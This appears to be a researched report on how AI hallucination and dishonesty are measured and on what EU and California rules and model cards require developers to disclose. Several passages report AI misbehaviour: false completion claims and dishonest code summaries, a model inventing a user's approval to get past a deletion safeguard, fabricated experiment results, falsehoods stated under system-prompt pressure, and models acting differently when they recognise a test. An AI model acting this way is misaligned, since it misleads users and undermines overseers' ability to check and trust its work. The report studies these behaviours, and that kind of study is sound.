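Search halved the average for Opus and cut it by less than a third for GPT-5.2. It helped most with research and medicine. The two small rises, for GPT-5.2 on law and Opus on coding, could be due to chance. The averages combine shares of responses for coding with shares of claims for the other subjects.

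The 84% rate counts true statements credited to the wrong paper as failures, so it isn't the share of statements that were false. Without search, a model has to cite sources from memory. The questions are also deliberately obscure, and half of the research questions come from papers with only 5 to 30 citations.

The errors that remained with search matter more to users than the averages. On research questions, search cut the share of Opus's claims with a missing or wrong reference from 38.6% to 7.0%, and GPT-5.2's from 28.1% to 6.4%. But the cited source still failed to support 29.5% of Opus's claims and 51.6% of GPT-5.2's. Someone has to read a real paper to discover that it doesn't contain what it was cited for, whereas a judge can expose an invented court decision with a quick search, as happened to Roberto Mata's lawyers.

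Part of the gap between the two models may come from the sources they chose. GPT-5.2 cited research papers more often, while Claude cited more encyclopedias. Many of the papers GPT-5.2 cited were PDFs that neither model could open from its search results. A model that cites easier sources will do better on this test, though a specialist might prefer the papers.

Fan and colleagues checked their judge against two postgraduate students, who spent about ten hours labeling roughly 120 claims. The judge matched the students' agreed labels on 97.0% of references and 87.9% of content decisions, compared with 81.8% for SAFE. The sample came from ten responses on research questions, so it doesn't show how accurate the judge is on law or medicine.

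Hallucination rates rose in later turns for the three subjects with citations. Fan and colleagues argue that a model builds on its own mistakes, because its input for each answer includes the whole conversation. Between 3% and 20% of the wrong references in first answers reappeared later, so repetition may explain only part of the rise. When Zhao and colleagues planted an error at the start of a biography, it barely affected the rest. Another possible cause of the rise is that follow-up questions ask for more obscure details. In coding, the rate fell over the conversation, apparently because users' requests narrow from building a program to fixing one function.

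More reasoning did not reliably reduce hallucination. On legal questions, GPT-5.2's hallucination rate fell from 46.4% with no reasoning to 28.8% at low effort, rose to 33.5% at medium and fell to 25.7% at high. Opus's rate stayed near 45% at every setting. Models that reasoned longer also cited more sources and made more claims, which gave them more chances to be wrong.

### Misread files and work that wasn't done

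An agent, a model that uses tools to carry out a task, also has to report correctly what its tools return. In one part of *HalluWorld*, Liu and colleagues test this by showing models the record of a session on a Linux computer, up to 60,000 characters long, and asking 529 questions about it. Of these, 187 test whether a model relies on an old value after the record has given a newer one. Another 107 test whether it gives a definite answer that the record can't support, and models often failed to abstain. A program grades every answer, which avoids the errors of a model judge.

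Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model, describes similar errors as input hallucinations and false completion claims. Input hallucination means inventing or materially misrepresenting the contents of files, tool outputs or earlier user messages. A model would do this if it reported that a spreadsheet has 400 rows when it has 300. A false completion claim means "claiming a task is complete, successful, or verified when it is not", as when a model says it has corrected the spreadsheet but hasn't.

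Anthropic measures both in an automated audit. For each model, it runs about 4,100 investigations based on about 2,100 scenarios, most of them written by hand. An investigator model plays the user, sets the instructions and supplies tools, some simulated and some connected to real, isolated computers. A judge model then scores the transcript on several dozen kinds of behaviour. In the audit of Mythos 5.1, Claude Mythos 5 was the judge and also an investigator, alongside a version of itself trained only to be helpful.

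Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 hallucinated inputs significantly less than earlier models and made fewer false completion claims. It published the results as charts of average scores on a scale that runs up to 10, which don't show how often the errors occurred. Suppose the lowest score is 1. A model that scores 9 in 41 of 4,100 investigations and 1 in the rest averages 1.08. A model that scores 2 in 328 investigations and 1 in the rest has the same average, although it misleads users eight times as often and less severely.

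The judge also scores nearly every transcript on nearly every behaviour, including conversations that offer little opportunity for it. Anthropic therefore uses the scores mainly to compare models, and these comparisons work only within one version of the audit. *Automated Behavioral Audit*, an outside summary of an earlier version, reports that Anthropic used 2,300 investigations for that version.

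A Claude model might favour another Claude model when judging it. Anthropic tested for this by telling models that Claude had written a bad transcript, and Mythos 5.1 became more lenient by only 0.1 points out of 10. Mythos 5, the actual judge, had shown no clear bias of this kind. A more serious possibility is that the judge misreads a long file in the same way as the model it is judging, and so misses the error.

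Anthropic lists other gaps. Most investigations are in English, and few cover very long sessions, where a model has the most material to lose track of. Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. In November, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) drew attention to Anthropic's finding that evidence from inside the model linked awareness of being tested to a concrete choice in 35% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.1 and 43% for its successor, Mythos 5.2. cheema objects that Anthropic barely estimates how this awareness changes the models' behaviour. A model that reports its work more carefully during a test would look better in the audit than in ordinary use.

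Anthropic published rates for one related error, in which a model's final report contradicts what the model did. It used a classifier to screen training episodes for such cases. In environments it had used to train several models, the classifier flagged 0.18% of episodes for Mythos 5.1, 0.46% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 0.59% for Claude Opus 4.6. The true rates are probably higher, because the classifier flags only clear-cut cases.

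The same behaviour can look far more common in a test designed to find it. In a company blog post on Anthropic's June 2026 system card, Digital Applied (2026) reports rates of dishonest code summaries of 65.2% for Sonnet 4.6 and 4.6% for Claude Fable 5. Sonnet's rate is about 140 times its rate in the training episodes. Sonnet's two rates are compatible because the training rate is a share of episodes of many kinds, while the test rate is a share of summaries in a test of this single behaviour.

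OpenAI reported two similar tests in the GPT-6 Astra card. The first counts misleading statements in a model's final message after a coding task, such as false claims that it completed an action, ran a check or is still working in the background. The second gives the model a task that would normally require a search, but makes the search tool unavailable, and counts how often the final message doesn't mention that the tool was unavailable. At maximum reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol's failure rate was 4 times Astra's on the first test and 10 times on the second.

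The card's text gives only these ratios, and the rates appear in charts. OpenAI chose the coding tasks to provoke false reports, and ran both tests without the instructions it gives models in its own products to discourage such reports. So neither test measures how often a programmer using Codex will receive a false report.

A simulation based on 54,218 tasks that OpenAI staff had done in Codex is closer to ordinary work. OpenAI's monitor flagged low-severity misbehaviour in 13.62% of Astra's runs and 19.46% of Sol's, so Astra's rate was 30% lower. That category includes overstated confidence and exaggerated success, but also faults such as ignoring instructions. Astra's advantage was much smaller here than on the tests designed to provoke failure, though the two measures don't count exactly the same behaviour.

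### Lack of knowledge or lack of honesty

People usually understand hallucination as a lack of knowledge, and dishonesty as saying something one has reason to think false. A model that invents a birthday is hallucinating in this sense if its training text never gave the date. A model that writes "all tests passed" without running any seems dishonest, because its input includes the record of the session. Transluce had caught o3 inventing actions in 2025, which raised the same problem of classification.

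A model can make errors about a conversation even when it has the record, since it can overlook a line in a long session just as it can overlook a clause in a contract. Anthropic found two rare examples while monitoring its own staff's use of Fable 5.1. In one, the model was counting alerts that no human had answered. It reported that a user, whose name it had made up, had told it "well done Claude!", and it reset the counter. In the other, it needed a user's explicit approval to delete something, and it made up a quotation in which the user approved.

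Both incidents involve invented user messages, so both fit Anthropic's definition of input hallucination. Deception is a more plausible explanation for the second, because the invented message got the model past a safeguard. The message could still have been a mistake, though, and the output alone isn't enough to tell which it was.

Anthropic has studied such errors by examining a model's internal activity with a natural language autoencoder, a tool that turns the numbers inside a model at a given word into a description in English. In one conversation, an early version of Mythos 5.1 rewrote the computer opponent for a browser game and reported that "in my runs" the second strategy won decisively, although the model had no way to run code. The tool's descriptions at those words included "fabricated-but-plausible experimental summary".

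This is better evidence of knowing fabrication than the false sentence alone, and it resembles the chains of thought in which o1-preview planned to format plausible web addresses. But the descriptions are also generated text and could be wrong. Anthropic mostly examined transcripts that its monitoring had flagged, so the example can't be used to estimate how often models fabricate knowingly.

Guessing falls between hallucination and dishonesty. Anthropic reported a surprising number of cases in which Claude Opus 5 confidently stated an answer it was unsure of. The model lacked the fact, as in a hallucination, but it also concealed its doubt. According to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, an outside summary of the system card for the earlier Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's idea of honesty includes not guessing when confidence is low. By that standard, even guessing a person's birthday can be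 dishonest.

MASK (Model Alignment between Statements and Knowledge) tries to measure dishonesty separately from factual accuracy. The tester establishes what the model believes, then uses the user's message or the system prompt (the standing instructions from whoever runs the product) to push it to say otherwise. The honesty rate is the share of prompts on which the model doesn't contradict its own belief. The table shows how the result can differ from that of a factual test.

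| Model's belief | Its statement under pressure | Factual test | MASK |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | True | Correct | Honest |
| True | False | Wrong | Dishonest |
| False | False | Wrong | Honest |
| False | True | Correct | Dishonest |

A model's MASK score therefore need not reflect how well informed it is. Mythos 5.1 had a lower honesty rate on 904 prompts than the other Claude models released since Mythos Preview, although the audit had found it somewhat more honest overall. When instructed to in system prompts, the model wrote that the moon landing was faked or that aliens built the pyramids. In its chain of thought, it identified the claims as false but judged them "low-harm". Greater knowledge or a search engine would not have prevented those answers. But a reader who can't see the system prompt is still given a false statement presented as fact, as with a hallucination.

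False-premise questions are harder to classify. If a user asks who signed a treaty that never existed, a model may supply names because it can't recognize the treaty as fictional, or because it goes along with the user even though it can. *Overview*, from the same outside summary, reports that Mythos Preview objected to false premises 80% of the time, the highest rate among the models compared. That figure doesn't show how much each cause contributed to the other 20%. A tester could distinguish them by asking in a fresh conversation whether the treaty exists, much as MASK first establishes a model's belief.

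Fan and colleagues found some evidence that models can recognise such inventions. In a separate set of 350 short questions, models abstained more often when asked about made-up artworks and papers than about obscure real ones. The team suggests that models guess about obscure real papers because these leave faint traces in the training data, which invented papers do not. If so, a test that asks only about fictional things would understate how often a model invents details about real ones.

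Developers have drawn the line between hallucination and dishonesty in different places, and Anthropic has moved its own.

| Behaviour tested | Model | Where the developer put it |
|---|---|---|
| Answering from memory | Claude 2.1 | Hallucination in the announcement, factual accuracy in the model card appendix |
| Answering from memory | Claude Mythos 5.1 | Honesty and hallucinations |
| Prompts with no valid answer | Gemini 1.0 | Factuality |
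| False premises | Claude Mythos Preview | Honesty and hallucinations |
| Misreporting inputs | Claude Mythos Preview | Honesty and hallucinations |
| Misreporting inputs | Claude Mythos 5.1 | Misleading users |
| Not mentioning a missing search tool | GPT-6 Astra | Alignment, under deceptive interactions |

Anthropic's Mythos Preview card groups false premises, MASK, input hallucination and factual errors in several languages under one heading. The Mythos 5.1 card has no separate section on false premises or on factual errors in other languages, so readers can't follow those results from one card to the next.

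Separating the tests makes sense, because teaching a model facts won't stop it from reporting work it never did. But a programmer who read only the "Hallucinations" section of the Astra card would miss the results on false reports about code. That section covers how the model handled ChatGPT conversations that users had flagged.

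## What developers must and do disclose, 2025 to 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic decided for themselves which errors to report as hallucination and which figures to publish. Developers must now document their models under the EU's AI Act, whose duties for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, and California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026. Neither law requires them to report a hallucination rate. The EU requires developers of the most advanced models to describe their tests, but mostly to regulators, not the public.

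### Documentation under the EU AI Act

The European Commission's *Article 53* page sets out the main disclosure duty under the EU AI Act as of July 2026. A developer must keep technical documentation on how it trained and tested a model, including "the results of its evaluation", and give it to the authorities on request. It must also give companies that build products on the model enough information to understand the model's capabilities and limitations. The developer must publish a summary of the training content but doesn't have to publish test results. Open-source models are exempt from the duties to inform authorities and other companies unless they pose a systemic risk, which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations.

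The EU AI Act requires a model's documentation to include "the results of its evaluation", which would seem to cover a hallucination rate if the developer has measured one. The Act's *Annex XI*, which sets the minimum contents, lists items such as architecture, training data, computing power and energy use for all models. It requires evaluation results only for models with systemic risk, along with the developer's criteria, metrics and method for identifying limitations. The annex doesn't specify which evaluations to run, so a developer that has never measured hallucination has no rate to document.

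Article 53 also lets the Commission prescribe measurement methods to make the documentation "comparable and verifiable". It specifically mentions computing power and energy use, but the provision covers the whole annex, so the Commission could arguably standardise factual tests too.

### The Code of Practice

Developers can show that they comply with the EU's rules by following a voluntary code published in July 2025. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI among the signatories. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta, Alibaba and DeepSeek are not on the list. Developers that don't sign must show compliance another way. According to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025), the EU's AI Office could enforce the rules from August 2026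 for new models and from August 2027 for older ones.

The code comes with a template, the European Commission's *Model Documentation Form*. The form has fields for the energy used in training, to two significant figures, and for the reasons behind the main design choices, with a recommended length of 200 words. Developers must also state how many data points their testing data contained, but the form has no field for test results, so they don't have to report how many the model got wrong.

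The transparency chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) leaves evaluation results to the *Safety & Security Chapter*, which applies only to models with systemic risk. That chapter requires developers to document the evaluations "conducted pursuant to this Chapter", meaning their evaluations of systemic risk. Annex XI of the Act does not limit documentation to those evaluations. A signatory could therefore follow the code and document less about factual errors than the wording of the Act suggests.

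Whether hallucination counts as a systemic risk is largely up to the developer. The chapter names a tendency to "hallucinate" as a possible source of such risk, alongside discriminatory bias and unreliable performance. But it specifies only four risks that every signatory must consider:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents
- loss of human control over a model
- large-scale cyberattacks
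- harmful manipulation of people's beliefs or behaviour

Signatories must also look for other risks, such as those to public health or fundamental rights. To count as systemic, a risk must be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, have a significant impact on the EU market and be able to spread at scale. Inventing people's birthdays does not meet the first condition, because small and weak models do it too.

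A developer could make a better case for including convincing medical errors. OpenAI argued in 2023 that hallucinations can become more dangerous as models improve, because users check the output less. On that view, part of the risk grows with capability. But a developer that preferred not to report its error rates could reasonably read the chapter as excluding these errors.

If a developer treated hallucination as a systemic risk, it would have to give the AI Office far more detail than companies usually publish. This would include all relevant results, an explanation of how it ran and scored each test, comparisons between model versions, and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs per test. The tests would also have to be reproducible. This information would have answered many of the questions that outsiders had about PersonQA, OpenAI's private test on facts about people. But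 the public would probably not have seen the answers, because signatories publish only a summary of their report, and only where that helps to assess or reduce systemic risk. They may also remove sensitive commercial information from the summary.

The chapter also requires reports on serious incidents, including deaths, serious harm to health, and breaches of EU law that protects fundamental rights. A false accusation of murder, like the one ChatGPT made against Arve Hjalmar Holmen, might fall into the last category. The AI Office would learn about examples of harmful errors from these reports, but not how often such errors occur.

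### California's law

California's law covers fewer companies. Its main duties fall on developers with annual revenues above $500 million whose models took more than 10²⁶ calculations to train, according to *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026). These companies must publish how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. According to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*, developers must also publish transparency reports that summarise a model's capabilities, intended uses, risk assessments, third-party evaluations and safeguards.

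Anyone can read these reports, unlike the documentation that the EU requires. But a developer can summarise a model's capabilities without saying how often it is wrong. The risk assessments cover only catastrophic risks, which the law defines as those that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. False answers usually cause harm one conversation at a time, so they might never meet that definition, even if the total harm is large. A California Assembly committee analysis described the bill as taking "a very light-touch approach" and as much narrower than a 2024 bill that the governor had vetoed.

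California's law is aimed at catastrophic risk and leaves out ordinary factual error. In the EU, this is more true of the code than of the Act.

| Text | Requires a hallucination rate? | Requires a test method? | Who receives the information |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, ordinary models | No | Testing process, in general terms | Authorities, on request |
| AI Act, models with systemic risk | Only as part of any results the developer has | Yes | Authorities, on request |
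| Model Documentation Form | No | No | Authorities and companies building on the model |
| Code's safety chapter | Only if the developer treats hallucination as a systemic risk | Yes, in that case | AI Office, with a possible public summary |
| California's law | No | Not for factual errors | The public |

### What recent system cards contain

Developers are not required to report a hallucination figure, and what they report has changed from one model to the next. The table compares three cards on the main details needed to interpret such a figure.

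| | GPT-5, August 2025 | GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Claude Mythos 5.1, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test | SimpleQA, and prompts resembling real use | ChatGPT conversations in which users had flagged an error | Closed-book questions |
| Main measure | Correct and wrong answers on SimpleQA; wrong claims and responses on the other prompts | Responses with any factual error, and responses that repeat the flagged one | Net score |
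| Abstentions | Given for SimpleQA | Not separated from correct answers | Described as less frequent than before |
| Who ran the test | OpenAI | OpenAI | Anthropic |

GPT-5's card was the most useful of the three for outsiders because they could rerun SimpleQA and calculate whichever measure they preferred. Nobody outside OpenAI can repeat the Astra test, because it uses private conversations. Readers who wanted to compare Astra with Anthropic's model had to rely on Artificial Analysis, which had asked both models the same questions.

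Other developers emphasise different topics in their documentation. *AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) reviewed documentation for five leading models. It found that xAI's documentation for Grok 4.1 concentrated on refusals, resistance to attack and dangerous uses, while Meta's documentation for Llama 4 emphasised environmental footprint, safeguards and fine-tuning. Google's documentation for Gemini 3 had detailed sections on training data, architecture and safety evaluations.

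### The 2025 transparency index

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators. Scores had risen in 2024, but the average then fell from 58 to about 41. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, and xAI and Midjourney scored lowest, with 14 each. The 2025 scores for the companies below, except xAI, are calculated from the published changes.

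| Developer | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 51 | 46 |
| Google | 47 | 41 |
| Amazon | 41 | 39 |
| OpenAI | 49 | 35 |
| Meta | 60 | 31 |
| xAI | – | 14 |

Part of the fall may come from changes in the index. The researchers rewrote many of the indicators and added companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek. They also had to gather the information themselves for six companies, whereas in 2024 every company submitted a report. Companies that write their own reports tend to score higher. But some companies did stop disclosing facts they had published before.

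Wan and colleagues found that companies usually publish test results but say too little about their methods for outsiders to reproduce the results. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its tests, so outsiders can't tell how much test questions in the training data raised the scores.

Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report*, the index's item-by-item record for o3, shows that the scores depend little on hallucination. OpenAI earned a point for measuring the model's risks before release, and cited its hallucination figures as part of the evidence. That point requires clear figures for most of the risks on a developer's own list. OpenAI listed biological and chemical threats, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement, so it could have earned the point without publishing a hallucination rate. It earned no point for reproducibility, because its public code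 didn't cover all of the risk tests.

### Studies of model cards

Mamirov and colleagues scored the documentation of 50 models in their *Atlas*. Hallucination was worth 4 of the 100 points each model could earn, and together the models lost 124 of the 200 points available (62%). They lost more points only on deceptive behaviour (148). Three language models rated each topic by majority vote as covered in detail, mentioned or absent, based on what a search tool had found. A model could therefore lose points because the search missed a document.

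The *Atlas* gave xAI about 80%, while the transparency index gave it 14 out of 100. The *Atlas* assigns 45% of its score to critical risks and safety tests, on which xAI publishes a fair amount. The index has many indicators for training data, computing power and a model's effects after release. Either score alone would mislead a buyer about how open xAI is on any particular subject.

*Atlas* also examined 100 model cards on Hugging Face and found 947 different section names. Information on how to use a model appeared under 97 of them. A reader or a program may therefore have trouble finding a hallucination figure even when a card contains one.

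Chae and colleagues searched the documentation of the 500 most downloaded models on Hugging Face in January 2026. Nearly all had a model card, and 75% had fields about safety. The team looked for words from each of NIST's risk categories, using "hallucinat*", "confabulat*" and "fabricat*" for confabulation. The third most common category appeared in 183 cards, and confabulation was not in the top three, so at most about 37% of the models had a card that used any of the confabulation terms. The number that reported a hallucination rate must be smaller, since many safety sections contain only general warnings.

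Word searches can also make documentation look better than it is. The search terms for chemical, biological and nuclear risks included "capabilit*", so a card that only praised a model's capabilities would have counted as covering them. The study's more reliable finding is that a model's popularity had almost no relationship with how much its card contained on these subjects.

In *Model Cards Revisited*, Puhlfürß, Butzke and Maalej (2025) compared ten model cards with 26 sets of guidelines on ethical AI. All ten cards described the quality of the training or evaluation data, process or results. None explained how the developer would keep the model accurate over time, although several of the guidelines call for this. Ten cards are too few to represent the field, and the team chose half of them because earlier studies had praised them, which if anything should have made the sample look better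 than average.

### Buyers and courts

*Blueprints of Trust* (Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the software company Red Hat, says that companies buying these products use accuracy results to estimate how likely a failure is and to decide where a person must check the output. It adds that the products are hard to compare because developers use different formats.

In its GPT-5 card, OpenAI reported that one model got about 1% and 4.5% of claims wrong on two kinds of prompt, and 40% of answers wrong on SimpleQA. A buyer needs to know which test is closest to its own work to decide whether checking the model's answers is worth the money. For example, if checking an answer costs $2, an unnoticed error costs $100, and checkers catch every error, checking saves money only when more than 2% of answers are wrong. The buyer would then pay for checks if it relied on the 4.5% rate,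 but not if it relied on the 1% rate.

Judges have had less need for error rates when lawyers file invented citations, because lawyers must check their citations however often a chatbot invents them. In June 2025, the High Court in London considered a claim against Qatar National Bank in which 18 of the 45 authorities cited did not exist. The client had found them using AI tools, and his solicitor had not checked them. The next month, a federal judge in Alabama removed three lawyers from a case over invented citations, reasoning that fines were not deterring others.

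Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris, keeps a public database of court decisions about filings with AI hallucinations. It held more than 500 by the end of 2025. The count shows that the problem outlasted the publicity about *Mata v. Avianca*, but it can't be turned into a rate because nobody knows how many filings lawyers and litigants drafted with AI, and many judgments don't identify the model. The total can rise even as models improve, because more people use chatbots or opponents check citations more carefully.

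Hallucination rates that could be compared across companies would matter more in lawsuits against developers. In May 2025, the Georgia court ruled for OpenAI against the radio host who had sued over a false claim of embezzlement. It considered whether OpenAI had been negligent, and the judge found that the plaintiff had offered no evidence of what a reasonable company in its position would have done to prevent errors. The plaintiff also did not rebut testimony from OpenAI's expert that the company led the industry in reducing them. A shared test might have supported or undermined that testimony. The companies' own figures could not have done so, because each company used different tests in the previous two years of system cards.

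In September 2025, a court in Hamburg issued an injunction against xAI because its chatbot Grok had falsely written that Campact, a German campaign group, received taxpayers' money. The court didn't need an error rate for Grok, because an injunction of this kind stops a particular falsehood. A negligence case, however, depends on whether the company took reasonable care, and error rates are evidence of that.

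### Objections to a required figure

Companies and researchers have several reasons, including cost, to resist a legal duty to publish a hallucination rate. Chae and colleagues note that compulsory disclosures such as nutrition labels and privacy notices often burden companies without helping readers, and can crowd out more useful information. Their response is that model documentation is written for technically skilled readers. This is a fair answer for an engineer choosing a model for a hospital, but less so for someone asking ChatGPT about a medicine. In their own proposed safety card, test results are optional and hallucination is only part of one tick box.

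The direct cost of testing is modest for a large developer. Google's checker SAFE cost about $0.49 per long response, so checking 3,000 responses would cost roughly $1,500. Writing good questions and having experts verify the checker's work would cost much more, and a small developer might struggle to afford this. The EU's code already allows simplified compliance for smaller companies.

Developers could also game a legal limit on the rate of wrong answers by training their models to decline more questions. The small model MiniCPM5-1B had a hallucination rate of 1% on Artificial Analysis's questions, but it would be a poor source of facts. Requiring developers to publish the numbers of correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions would reveal this tactic.

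Chae and colleagues also worry about "safetywashing", in which a company meets a formal measure without making its product much safer. A developer could do this by choosing an easy test, even if it had to publish the counts. A regulator could prescribe the test, but developers would then tune their models to it, and the questions would leak into training data if they were public. If the questions were secret, outsiders couldn't check whether they were fair. The best compromise is probably an independent tester with private, regularly renewed questions, though everyone would have to trust the tester.

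False precision is a more serious objection. OpenAI changed Astra's published rate from 4.2% to 2% and back again in less than two days. Testing more responses reduces sampling error. At a true rate of 2%, about 3,000 independent responses give a margin of error of half a percentage point either way. But a larger sample doesn't correct a biased grader. OpenAI's grader for GPT-5 disagreed with people on a quarter of the claims they both judged, and a margin based on sample size wouldn't reflect that.

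These objections apply more to requiring companies to publish a single percentage than to requiring them to explain the percentages they already publish. A 2024 settlement with Texas already requires Pieces Technologies to explain any rate it advertises. An equivalent rule for system cards would require the definition of an error, the source and number of the prompts, the three counts, and the grader's measured error rate. A developer could publish all of these without revealing any test questions.
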